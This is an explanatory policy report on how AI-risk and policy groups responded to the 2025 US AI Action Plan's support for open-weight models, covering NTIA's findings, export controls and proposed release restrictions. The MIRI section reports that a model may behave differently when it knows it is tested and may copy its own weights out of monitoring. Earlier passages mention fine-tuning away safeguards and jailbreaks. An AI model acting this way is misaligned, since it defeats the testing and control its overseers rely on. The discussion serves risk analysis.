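# How AI-risk organizations responded to the 2025 US AI Action Plan's support for open-weight models

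## What the July 2025 plan says about open-weight models

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. On 23 July 2025 the White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", a list of recommendations to federal agencies. One section recommended that the government create a supportive environment for such models.

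The July 2025 plan's passage on open-weight models consists of two paragraphs and five recommended actions. Groups that work on the risks of advanced AI reacted to the plan in different ways. Some had asked the White House in March 2025 to restrict the release of dangerous models, while some policy groups had asked it to help Americans build more open ones. Several praised the plan's testing measures and did not address open weights.

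### Why publishing weights is permanent

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output for a given input. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), explains the consequences of making weights public.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Users send requests through a website or programming interface and receive only the answers. The developer can monitor use, refuse requests and cut off access.

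Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data. This takes far less money and skill than building a model from scratch. Fine-tuning can teach the model a neglected language, but it can also remove the safeguards that made it refuse dangerous requests. Users can also run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do with it. This allows a hospital to keep patient records in-house, but it also gives privacy to people who want to misuse the model.

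Taking down a model's files does not help once other people have copies. Mistral, a French developer, released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no one party controls distribution. NTIA concluded that the release of weights "cannot feasibly be reversed".

People can "jailbreak" closed models with cleverly worded prompts, and some developers let customers fine-tune them remotely. But a developer who handles the requests can moderate them, and NTIA found that the same countermeasures do not work reliably on published weights. A group without the money to train a leading model may well be able to afford to modify a published one. Critics of open release use the word "proliferation" for this spread of dangerous capabilities to actors who could not have built them themselves.

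The plan covers open-source and open-weight models under one heading and describes both in one sentence. In principle, "open-source" is the stricter term, because an open-source model comes with its code and enough information about its training data for others to study and rebuild it. In practice, people use the two terms loosely. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, told the White House in its comment on the plan that a formal definition of open-source AI would be premature, and it used "open" for any model with public weights and a permissive licence.

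### Federal policy before the plan

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, published on GovInfo, directed the Commerce Department to collect information on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The reporting requirements also covered computing clusters with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at its peak would take just under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

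Companies above the threshold had to report their training activities, who held the model weights, how those weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. These included tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software vulnerabilities, or replicate itself. The requirement applied to both open and closed models. The provisions did not set a passing score for the tests or prohibit anyone from publishing weights.

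Biden ordered a study of the publication of model weights. In the order, he acknowledged substantial benefits to innovation and "substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards within the model". NTIA received 332 public comments and reported in July 2024.

It considered three options: restricting publication, monitoring the field while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or actively promoting openness. It chose monitoring, concluding that the evidence was not enough to establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

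Much of that conclusion rests on the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. NTIA's version has three conditions, and a risk must meet all of them:

- It must be greater for models with published weights than for comparable closed ones.
- It must be greater for these large models than for smaller models or for other technology. If an ordinary search engine turns up the same information, the model has added nothing.
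- It must come from future releases, over and above the models that are already public, since nobody can withdraw those.

This is a sensible way to avoid blaming open models for harms that other computer technology already makes possible. NTIA cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

NTIA recognized a problem with the third condition. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so evidence strong enough to justify restricting a dangerous model might arrive only after its release. NTIA therefore proposed using closed models as an early warning, since leading closed models usually acquire a capability months or years before open ones match it. It called this interval the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to measure it.

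The system NTIA recommended had three steps: collect evidence, compare it with thresholds fixed for each risk, and act when a threshold is crossed. In an appendix's example, if someone with a specialized master's degree could use a language model to make a weapon, with materials from a specialty supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the responsible agency should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. NTIA also wanted the government to define which models should undergo testing before their developers publish the weights. It admitted that the government lacked the capacity to do much of this.

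President Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025 and ordered a new action plan three days later. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which went out on 6 February, gave the public until 15 March to send responses of up to 15 pages. "Open source development" was one of some twenty suggested topics, along with risks, export controls and national security. NITRD (2025), the federal office that coordinates computing research, counted 10,068 responses. When these were published on 24 April, the White House's accompanying announcement, *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), gave examples of the subjects raised, from chip manufacturing to workforce training, but did not include open models among them.

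### The case the White House made

The plan's section on open models is called "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an online archive's copy of the text, gives the plan's reasons for supporting open models in full. Startups can use them flexibly without depending on a closed provider. Businesses and governments often hold sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside company. Academic researchers often need a model's weights and training data to run rigorous experiments.

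The plan's research argument supports open-source models in the strict sense, with published training data, because a developer can release a model's weights without its data. The plan obscures this difference by treating open-source and open-weight models as one category, and its recommended actions do not encourage developers to disclose data.

The plan also makes a strategic argument for open models. It says they could become global standards in some areas of business and in research, which gives them "geostrategic value", and that America needs leading open models "founded on American values". The section does not name China, but China is evidently the competitor. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an annotated copy of the plan by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Caleb Withers wrote that Chinese open-weight models were beating American ones in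 both capability and usage. He thought correcting this should be the priority.

Chinese companies can also download open-weight models, which complicates the plan's strategic argument for supporting them. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described the support as unexpected because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared. The plan's section on open-weight models does not weigh this drawback or any other, and it does not mention misuse.

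The White House wrote that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", which is the plan's important line for anyone worried about risk. It also wrote that the government should create "a supportive environment for open models". So the plan proposes no licence or approval for publishing weights, and it does not press closed developers to release theirs. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who had helped write the research institute Ai2's comment, wrote in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* that the government can do little except stay out of the way if the models are to come from the big laboratories, and that otherwise someone has to fund organizations that will build them.

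Withers thought the sentence arguably left room for NTIA's position that restrictions might one day be appropriate. The wording seems to support that reading, since "fundamentally" does not mean "always". But NTIA had kept restrictions available as an option by describing what would trigger them, and the plan describes no trigger.

### Five actions, one of them about open models

FedScoop (2025), a news site that covers federal technology, reported that the plan strongly endorsed open-source AI. The plan's policy statement does so, but the actions listed under it are less substantial. None specifies a sum of money, and only the last mentions open models.

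The first is to improve the financial market for computing power. Startups and academics who want a lot of it must often sign long contracts with the big cloud companies. Lambert's typical case was a two- or three-year commitment to get a low price on a thousand AI chips. The White House wanted something like commodity markets, where buyers can purchase for immediate use (a spot market) or fix a price for later delivery (a forward market). This would make computing power easier to buy but would not fund it. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of all 103 of the plan's recommendations, found that by late August 2026 the government had created no such market, though the chipmaker NVIDIA and six financial institutions had signed preliminary agreements for private versions.

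The second and third actions concern the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme that gives researchers computing power, models and data. One is to get technology companies to contribute more to its pilot phase, and the other is to build a "lean and sustainable" operation that can serve more people. Vivek Chilukuri, also at CNAS, traced the programme to a bipartisan 2020 bill and said it was meant to prevent a split between those who have computing power and those who do not.

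NAIRR is the only item in the section that distributes resources. The Wilson Center says it has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with resources from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. In 2024, NTIA singled it out as a promising way to subsidize open models because its workplan included open-source and open-science principles. However, researchers can use NAIRR without publishing any model weights. Lambert objected that the programme gives small portions to many teams, which is crucial for research but does not get a first-rate open model built, because that takes a great deal of computing in one place.

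The fourth action is a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan to guide federal investment. NITRD had asked for public input on it on 29 April, almost three months before the White House listed it as a recommendation. Such a plan can direct money toward open models or away from them, but the action itself does neither.

Only the fifth recommended action is specifically about open models. It calls for NTIA, which wrote the 2024 report, to "convene stakeholders" to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them. Lambert welcomed this. He argued that American companies release few open models partly because doing so has little business value, and that more customers might change that. This is plausible, though it would work slowly.

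All five recommendations also have limited force because the plan does not bind federal agencies. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasted the plan with the three executive orders that Trump signed alongside it, which do bind agencies. Those orders dealt with ideological bias in government AI, permits for data centers, and exports of American technology.

### The testing measures and open release

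*America's AI Action Plan* treats dangerous capabilities as a serious concern, but separately from open weights. It covers open weights under its first pillar, on innovation, and national-security testing and biosecurity at the end of its third, on diplomacy and security.

The most substantial measure there gives a leading role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body in the Commerce Department, formerly called the AI Safety Institute. CAISI is to evaluate the most advanced models, in partnership with their developers, for risks such as cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The text does not specify whether testing should happen before a release, and it attaches no consequence to a bad result.

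The plan says that because America leads, the risks in American frontier models are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. This rationale is close to NTIA's "runway" argument, which used the same kind of lag to predict what open models would soon be able to do, and so what capabilities anyone might soon have, whereas the plan applies it only to rival states.

A separate section, on building an "evaluations ecosystem", is mostly about reliability. It calls for guidelines to help agencies test the systems they use, research into measurement, realistic testbeds, and meetings at least twice a year to share methods. Elsewhere, the plan directs CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to look for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems that Americans use. It also directs intelligence agencies to collect information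 on foreign frontier projects. Some of these foreign models have public weights, but the plan singles them out for their origin.

The plan's biosecurity section would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The requirement would be backed by enforcement rather than voluntary attestation. Suppliers would also share data on suspicious customers. These measures don't depend on controlling the model, so they protect against misuse of open and closed models alike. In 2024, NTIA had similarly advised officials to ask whether a risk is better handled downstream of the weights. A year after the plan's release, the Wilson Center's audit found neither the new enforcement mechanism nor the data-sharing arrangement, though it noted that some of the work might not be public.

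None of these passages mentions open weights or makes publication depend on a test. Two others come closer. In the introduction, which CNAS reproduced, the White House wrote that the country must prevent malicious actors from misusing or stealing its advanced technology and monitor for unforeseen risks. A later section mentions balancing "the dissemination of cutting-edge AI technologies with national security concerns". The only action listed under it is to help American developers protect their work from hackers and insiders, although the phrase could be read to cover the publication of weights. The plan thus, a little oddly, involves the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies in preventing the theft of a model's weights but lets the developer decide whether to publish them.

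Of NTIA's three options, the White House adopted the third, promoting openness, and much of the evidence-gathering from the second. It left out the thresholds that were meant to connect them. NTIA had wanted monitoring in place because "incentivizing openness may well exacerbate many of the risks" it had described. The plan does not prevent CAISI from testing an open model before release if the developer agrees. When Trump ordered a voluntary framework for pre-release testing in June 2026, officials at first left out open-weight models, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that August.

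## Why the Future of Life Institute and MIRI wanted release restricted

The plan let developers decide whether to publish their models' weights. In March 2025, two organizations that warn of AI escaping human control had asked the White House for restrictions. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that organized a 2023 open letter on AI, wanted export controls on the most dangerous models, with no exemption for open ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, wanted the government to restrict the proliferation of dangerous AI.

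FLI assumed that a government agency could pick out the few models too dangerous to publish. MIRI doubted that anyone could yet do this reliably, which is an objection to both FLI's proposal and the plan.

### FLI's "RESTRICT" models

In *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, Jason Van Beek (2025), FLI's chief government affairs officer, set out the institute's requests. He had spent twenty years on the staff of John Thune, by then the Senate majority leader, and knew his audience. He described loss of control over AI as a threat to the presidency, and open release of the strongest models as a "free giveaway" of American technology to adversaries.

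He named the models he was worried about RESTRICT models, for "Regulated Export Systems with Top-tier Risk Implications for Critical Technology". He called them a small category and granted that not all models are dangerous. An expert body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, would decide which models belonged in the category. It would consider three factors:

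- **Cyberattack.** Van Beek feared models that speed up the discovery of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to the people who would have to fix them, and that automate attacks on power grids, financial systems or military command.
- **Terrorism, especially with biological weapons.** A model that designs new molecules or analyses genetic sequences could let a small group attempt what has so far taken a state's resources and expertise.
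- **Intelligence assessments.** The intelligence agencies know something about what foreign adversaries can do and intend to do. Van Beek wanted their advice so that restrictions could be targeted at the capabilities that would help those adversaries most.

He gave no test scores, no computing threshold for the models and no rule for combining the factors. NIST would have to work these out, which is the hardest part of the job. A developer could test whether its own model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons before deciding whether to publish it, but could not check the model against a classified assessment. It might therefore not learn that a release was illegal until the government told it.

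RESTRICT models would be subject to export control, and Van Beek wrote that there should be no exception for open-source models. He accepted that open release can help research around the world, but thought large technology companies might "inadvertently arm adversaries" by publishing their most powerful models. Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, had said that its terms of service prohibit dangerous uses. Van Beek replied that such terms are unlikely to dissuade foreign agents.

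He also wanted enforcement built into the hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, would license the chips in any cluster above a certain computing threshold. Authorized servers would regularly send signals renewing the licence, and a chip would disable itself if the signals stopped or if it detected that it was outside an approved area. Tamper-resistant modules would make these controls hard to circumvent. Chipmakers would also have to build in a secure way to locate the chips, so that the government could detect a foreign adversary running a RESTRICT model.

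### How US export rules treat published weights

FLI's demand went against a distinction in export law. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS has long counted making software available for download outside the United States as an export. BIS did not count it as an export when a foreigner used software on an American server without being able to download it or receive any code. By that reasoning, sending a model's weights abroad is an export, but answering a foreigner's questions through a website is not.

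However, the export rules exclude "published" information. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, this means information that is generally available to the public. A company may therefore need a licence to send secret weights to one foreign customer, but if it posts the same weights publicly, it can argue that it has published them. When a model is dangerous, the exclusion exempts the form of release that spreads the model furthest, though the same exclusion makes sense for scientific papers.

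The Biden administration kept this distinction in the first export control on model weights, which was part of the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025. The framework was mostly about chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security added a control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models. According to the law firm Milbank, these were models whose weights are not published.

*What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, explains that BIS set its threshold by the amount of computation used in training, as a stand-in for capability, as Biden's 2023 order had done. BIS also sorted countries into three tiers. Nobody could export the weights of models above the threshold to a country in the third tier. In the rest of the world, only companies with headquarters in the first tier could store them, and only in data centers that met strict standards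 for cybersecurity, physical security, personnel and supply chains. BIS exempted open-weight models from all of this, so a company could have avoided these restrictions by publishing a model's weights online.

The framework never affected weights in practice. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the repeal also removed the export classification for AI model weights. This ended the control on closed weights, which FLI had asked the government to extend to open ones.

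The administration has nevertheless used export controls against closed models in another way. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reported that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it abruptly disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The licence requirement is hard to reconcile with BIS's historical position on remote access.

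The Anthropic case gives some idea of what FLI's proposal would have meant for open models. A developer who puts weights on a public website can't check the nationality of everyone who downloads them either. If the law requires a licence before any foreigner receives a model, with no exception for published files, the developer needs the government's permission to publish at all. Van Beek's proposal would have worked as a ban on publishing the most dangerous models, though he did not call it one.

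### Could the proposal work against a file already online?

The proposal is most plausible before a model is released, because few American companies can train one near the frontier, the government knows who they are, and a company with offices and investors is unlikely to defy a licensing requirement. The requirement would face lawsuits. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections either way. FLI's submission includes no such protections, though careful drafting might overcome a legal challenge.

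Export controls can do much less once a model's weights are public. Punishing the original publisher does not retrieve the copies. The government could still forbid Americans to send the weights abroad, but foreigners could get them without American help. The chip measures are the only part of FLI's proposal that could affect someone who already has the weights, and they have several gaps.

Van Beek wanted geolocation to help detect an adversary running a RESTRICT model, but a chip's location does not reveal what the chip is computing. Geolocation alone would detect only an adversary using a licensed chip. Somebody would also have to inspect the chip's workload, and van Beek did not propose a way to do that.

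Another problem is that FLI's licences would apply to large clusters, but running or fine-tuning a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. A threshold high enough to spare ordinary businesses would probably miss many people who misuse a downloaded model, while a much lower one would require BIS to license a large share of the world's routine computing. Whatever the threshold, chips sold before the rule would lack the security modules, and chips made by foreign companies might too.

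In 2024, MIRI mentioned research on "hardware-specific" models, which would help because their weights run only on certain restricted chips, so a stolen copy would be useless on any others. But the developer has to build in this restriction beforehand, and a model limited to approved chips would hardly count as open.

The chip controls might still hinder a foreign government that wanted to run a very large model at scale on smuggled American hardware. But they would do little to stop terrorists from using a model to build a bioweapon, the example Van Beek gave to justify the proposal, because a small group may need only one copy of the model and a modest number of machines.

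An article in Just Security, another publication on national security law, concluded that export controls on open models would probably be "porous and ineffective". It recommended assessing each model's risk and choosing how to release it accordingly, rather than trying to keep particular actors away from public information. This is a good objection to controls that take effect after publication, but a weaker one to FLI's red lines, because deciding that a model is too dangerous to publish is also a decision about how to release it.

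### Antitrust action and restricted release

FLI was also worried about concentrated power. In the same submission, Van Beek wrote that the largest technology companies should not hold dominant control over AI. He cited a January 2025 staff report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on the multi-billion-dollar partnerships that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft formed with AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He asked the competition authorities to strengthen merger review, watch for collusion between developers and large technology companies, and require notice of AI acquisitions before they close. An earlier FTC study had found that five large technology companies did not report 94 acquisitions that were above the size threshold for reporting, though exemptions can apply.

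Critics often say that restriction favours a few firms, and here they seem partly right. Published weights let a business use a strong model without buying access from one of the companies Van Beek wanted to rein in. If developers are not allowed to publish the best models, customers who need them have to buy access from a closed provider. Merger review can stop Microsoft from buying a rival, but it does not give customers a free alternative to Microsoft's partner.

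*Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), from the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, describes the competitive effect of open models well. It answers a critic who feared that free open models would destroy the investment needed for frontier research. It argues that free substitutes pose very little threat if customers keep paying for the best closed models, and that customers who switch have decided the premium is not worth paying. On this view, open models help hold down the prices of closed ones, and a government that removes the strongest open models also removes some of that pressure on prices.

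In FLI's defence, the rule would have burdened at least one Big Tech company, since FLI's submission singled out Meta for releasing models. Van Beek also meant the restricted category to be small. Startups, universities and hospitals could have kept using every open model below NIST's red lines, and most of them probably do not need one that can find zero-day vulnerabilities.

This is less reassuring if the restricted category grows. FLI's thresholds are based on what a model can do. If NIST kept them fixed as models improved, more models would exceed them each year, until most of the models businesses wanted to use were restricted. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal to tie the openness of each release to a risk assessment, describes open models as rapidly closing the performance gap with closed ones. If they are also catching up in dangerous capabilities, the conflict between FLI's two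 requests will get worse over time.

The requests are compatible. It is reasonable to accept less competition to keep a weapon away from terrorists, and Van Beek could have argued that restricting open release makes antitrust enforcement more necessary, but he did not discuss the trade-off. Tech Policy Press, a technology policy site, has published the position that open models promote competition and banning them would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should have to reduce risks as other developers do. This position handles the trade-off better, though it does not settle what to do about an open model whose risks its developer cannot reduce.

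### MIRI's argument that nobody can clear a model for permanent release

MIRI made its fullest case about open weights in *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), a ten-page comment for the study of published weights that Biden had ordered from NTIA. This was a year before the White House asked for comments on the AI Action Plan.

MIRI thought the open models of March 2024 were probably not capable enough to be catastrophically dangerous. But it wanted to set a precedent for later models, under which developers would release weights only if they could be confident that doing so would not cause significant harm.

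The argument for restricting release starts from the fact that developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. MIRI quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had called such predictions a "fun guessing game".

Testing a finished model helps, but it cannot prove that the model is safe. When testers fail to get dangerous help from a model, the model may be unable to give it, or the testers may not have found the right method. People keep finding new methods, such as better prompts, fine-tuning, and "scaffolding", software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. MIRI noted that such techniques have made finished models more capable in ways that are difficult to foresee. A model can therefore pass every test at release and become dangerous a year later without anyone training a new one.

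When a new technique appears, the developer of a closed model can block it or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can use them, "no matter how malicious or incautious". Developers who publish weights therefore have to be right in advance about every technique that people will invent later, while those who offer a closed service can reconsider at the next review.

This is a strong argument, and the part about irreversibility is not in serious dispute, since NTIA agreed. It is less clear how much confidence MIRI's standard demands. Taken strictly, "nobody can rule out dangerous capabilities" would forbid the release of any model, including the ones MIRI was content to leave alone. MIRI evidently meant a looser standard, under which a model can be so far from dangerous that no plausible improvement would make it dangerous. But MIRI did not specify how far from dangerous a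 model must be, and a regulator would need to know that.

MIRI described a test for misuse. A human evaluator would try to get the model's help with a dangerous task, such as developing a biological weapon, using every feasible enhancement. If the evaluator failed, and had good reason to think the attempt had drawn out the model's full abilities, the developer might consider the model safe to release in that respect. MIRI said that outside evaluators should take part and that the tests should cover a range of dangerous behaviours. It also cautioned that someone might discover a better technique afterwards.

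MIRI was more pessimistic about models that might cause harm on their own. A sufficiently capable model might recognize that it was being tested and behave differently, so the results would reveal little about its behaviour in use. MIRI cited an early sign of this in Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model released that month. It also worried about "self-exfiltration", in which an AI system copies its own weights to somewhere nobody can monitor it. Large developers might eventually learn to prevent this, but if the weights were public, smaller and less careful groups would run the same model without those precautions.

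MIRI also argued from the companies' own safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both require stronger protections as models become more capable, and a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of those protections. MIRI inferred that publishing a sufficiently powerful model would be inappropriate under these policies. The inference is sound, and it applies to any developer that admits its model is safe only with such protections.

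NTIA read similar evidence and reached a different conclusion, mainly because it wanted evidence of marginal risk before the government restricted a release, while MIRI wanted evidence of safety before a developer made one. Both agreed that the evidence was thin, and in that case the outcome mostly depends on who has the burden of proof. MIRI's approach looks better the worse the possible harm is, and MIRI was thinking about human extinction. NTIA's approach is more natural for someone who expects at most somewhat easier cyberattacks.

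MIRI acknowledged that open access lets many more outside researchers study how models work and how to make them safer, and called this an important consideration in favour of making current models more open. For future models, it suggested that the government pay for limited access to their internals, perhaps through NAIRR, so that researchers could study them without the weights spreading. The plan also used NAIRR to meet researchers' needs, but as part of a programme to encourage open models, whereas MIRI wanted it as a substitute for opening the dangerous ones.

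### Open release in MIRI's wider programme

MIRI's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, submitted to the White House, called for restricting dangerous proliferation, increasing government capacity, maintaining American technological leadership, and coordinating with China. MIRI said its recommendations would strengthen American policy regardless of one's views on extinction risk. That fairly describes the argument about irreversibility, which applies equally to biological weapons and rogue AI.

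On 14 May 2025, MIRI commented on the Diffusion Framework, which the administration abandoned that month. MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) generally supported the framework as a way to improve national security and reduce catastrophic risk, and suggested changes, including to how the rule defined controlled models in relation to open-weight ones. MIRI was thus willing to back a rule that exempted published weights, presumably because it valued the controls on chips and the security requirements for closed models.

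*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's research agenda from the same month, explains why those controls mattered to MIRI. It compares several courses the world might take. In a "Light-Touch" world, governments regulate AI about as loosely as they do today. In another, countries use sabotage and deterrence to slow each other's AI development. MIRI judged that every course except one, "Off Switch and Halt", carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. It urged the United States to build the capability to halt dangerous AI activities and to prepare for international agreements.

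The plan's approach to open weights fits the Light-Touch world and makes a halt harder to carry out. A government that wants to stop dangerous work on closed models can go to a limited number of companies and data centers. If the strongest models are public, it also has to deal with everyone who has a copy and enough chips to improve it. Unrestricted release could therefore make a halt impossible, although restricting release would not be enough to produce one.

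Such a government would also have to watch a growing amount of computing. In its comment to NTIA, MIRI estimated that better algorithms halve the computation needed to train an equally powerful model about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take only about an eighth as many two years later. MIRI concluded that regulators must be able to lower their thresholds quickly. It also follows that a ban on publishing a model only delays the point at which other people can afford to train its equal.

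ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, asked the White House for rules that would have constrained open models, though its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) does not mention open weights. It proposes a regulator that would license anyone training a model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold at which Biden's order had required a report. Data centers and developers who build applications on a licensed model would also need licences. These developers would have to declare their purpose, and modified models would have to stay within the safety rules.

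It is hard to see how a developer could publish weights under such a regime, because the regulator could not know who had downloaded the model, what they were building or how they had modified it. ControlAI also wanted an expert board that could order a dangerous model shut down, but nobody can enforce that order on copies on private machines. Although ControlAI never explicitly asked for it, a regulator that took its mandate seriously would probably refuse to license open release above the threshold.

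### FLI's reaction to the plan

After the White House published the plan, FLI's Michael Kleinman called parts of it a "step in the right direction", which does not amount to approval of the section on open weights. His response was still milder than one might expect from an organization that had asked for mandatory off-switches, an end to the free release of frontier models, and a moratorium on AI systems that might escape human control.

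Shortly before the plan was published, FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel, listed what a serious plan should contain in a short talk, *The White House AI Action Plan*. He wanted a government body with clear responsibility for oversight, and thought NIST could be a good one. He also wanted mandatory testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, controls on chips, a shutdown mechanism for all models, and incident reporting. FLI might therefore have found something to like in the White House's plan, which gave CAISI the job of evaluating models for much the same weapons risks, though it did not make the tests mandatory. Brakel's list did not include open weights, but he had only a few minutes and spent most of them criticizing corporate lobbyists, so the omission is weak evidence that FLI had lost interest in the subject.

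MIRI's and ControlAI's submissions and MIRI's two documents from May predate the plan, so they show what these groups wanted but not how they reacted to it. The plan's section on open models probably disappointed them.

### The reply that Chinese models are available anyway

The most common reply to FLI and MIRI is that an American restriction would not stop anyone from getting open models, because Chinese companies publish them too. According to an August 2026 article in Just Security, most governments, universities and startups will never have the money to build a frontier model, and many cannot afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones, so they will build on open models from whichever country publishes them. The article argues that if the United States shut down its own open-weight development, China would probably not slow down, and the world would adopt Chinese models instead.

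The reply is a strong argument against a broad restriction. If a Chinese model with the same dangerous abilities is already public, releasing an American one adds little risk, and keeping it private gives up influence. This was close to the situation in July 2025, if Withers was right about the Chinese lead in open-weight models. A rule like FLI's would have restricted few American open models at that point, unless NIST had set its thresholds very low.

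The objection that Chinese companies would release comparable models anyway is much weaker when an American developer is about to publish something that no Chinese company can match. The release would give everyone, including Chinese laboratories, an ability they lacked. FLI wrote its proposal for frontier models, where this is most likely to happen. A restriction would delay access until others caught up, and MIRI's own figures suggest that the delay would be short. In 2024 MIRI compared Mixtral 8x7B with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and estimated that open models lagged the frontier by roughly two years. Whether that delay justifies the restriction depends on how people use the time, for instance to patch software or to make DNA suppliers screen their orders.

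Neither FLI's rule nor any other American rule about publishing would help if a Chinese company released a model that crossed the danger line first. MIRI proposed coordination with China, and ControlAI proposed an international deal under which other countries would accept American standards for reducing risk. In the meantime, the United States can try to limit the computing power that Chinese developers train on. The November 2026 rule does this by requiring licences for chips bound for overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Khawam holds that export controls can still work when weights are published, but only "at the right chokepoints", and chips are easier to stop at a border than files.

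## Policy groups that asked for American open models

Partly because Chinese open models were spreading, several policy groups asked the White House in March 2025 to help Americans publish more open models. They wanted people who were going to build on an open model anyway to choose an American one.

These groups work on innovation, national security or civil liberties, and none is an AI-safety organization in the way FLI and MIRI are. Still, most took catastrophic misuse seriously, and the Institute for Progress agreed with FLI that some models are too dangerous to release openly.

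### Where the Institute for Progress drew the line

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a non-partisan innovation policy think tank, wanted the United States to support "a thriving open-source ecosystem" for all models except those with "highly offense-favored capabilities" in areas like cybersecurity and biotechnology. It wrote that the country would need to keep those models secure from adversaries.

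IFP did not define "offense-favored". The term most naturally means that a capability helps attackers more than defenders, which is harder to establish than whether a model has the capability at all. A model that finds software flaws, for example, helps both the people exploiting them and the people fixing them. IFP expected AI to speed up cyberattacks, but also to help programmers write "formally verified" software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it does what its programmers specified. Whether a strong cyber model is offense-favored therefore depends partly on how fast defenders can patch, which can't be determined by testing the model alone.

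Unpublished models can still be stolen. IFP thought AI companies were spending too little on protection from state-backed hackers because a company that spends more risks falling behind its rivals. It said no AI training data center yet met "Security Level 4" in a RAND framework, which requires a facility to withstand routine attacks from the most capable states. IFP wanted the Defense Department to build a pilot data center to that standard and companies to accept security requirements in return for federal help with construction.

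IFP did not say who would stop a company from publishing an offense-favored model. FLI had wanted export licences for such models, as well as chips that could disable themselves. IFP's export proposals covered chips rather than weights, and it warned against insecure "kill switches" that would make foreign buyers distrust American hardware.

### IFP's doubt about favouring American models

IFP began its economic case with ordinary open-source software, which it credited with $8.8 trillion of value to users. That figure is weak evidence for the value of open AI models, but IFP also cited their privacy and flexibility, as the plan later would. It added that they have lower running costs, which matter to researchers on small budgets, and offer the control that governments and operators of critical infrastructure require.

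IFP compared downloads of American and Chinese open models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In the previous month, people had downloaded Meta's open models about 30 million times and those of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek about 15 million times. DeepSeek also had by far the most popular open reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering. IFP concluded that the American ecosystem was strong but that Chinese developers were catching up.

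Downloads are a crude measure of use, since one company can download a model many times for testing and another can download it once and serve a million customers. The comparison also left out Alibaba. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China, reported that Alibaba's Qwen family had become the largest model ecosystem on Hugging Face, with more than 100,000 derivatives (versions modified by other people).

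IFP was unusually candid about how hard this is to address. It wrote that models have "very low switching costs for most users", so a government that helps an American model win customers this year may see them leave the next. Public goods such as open datasets help foreign developers as much as American ones.

IFP saw governments and large organizations as an exception, because they go through long evaluations and negotiations before adopting a model and may be reluctant to repeat them. It therefore wanted policy to make American models "sticky" by improving their reliability and ensuring that the first open model for each new application was American.

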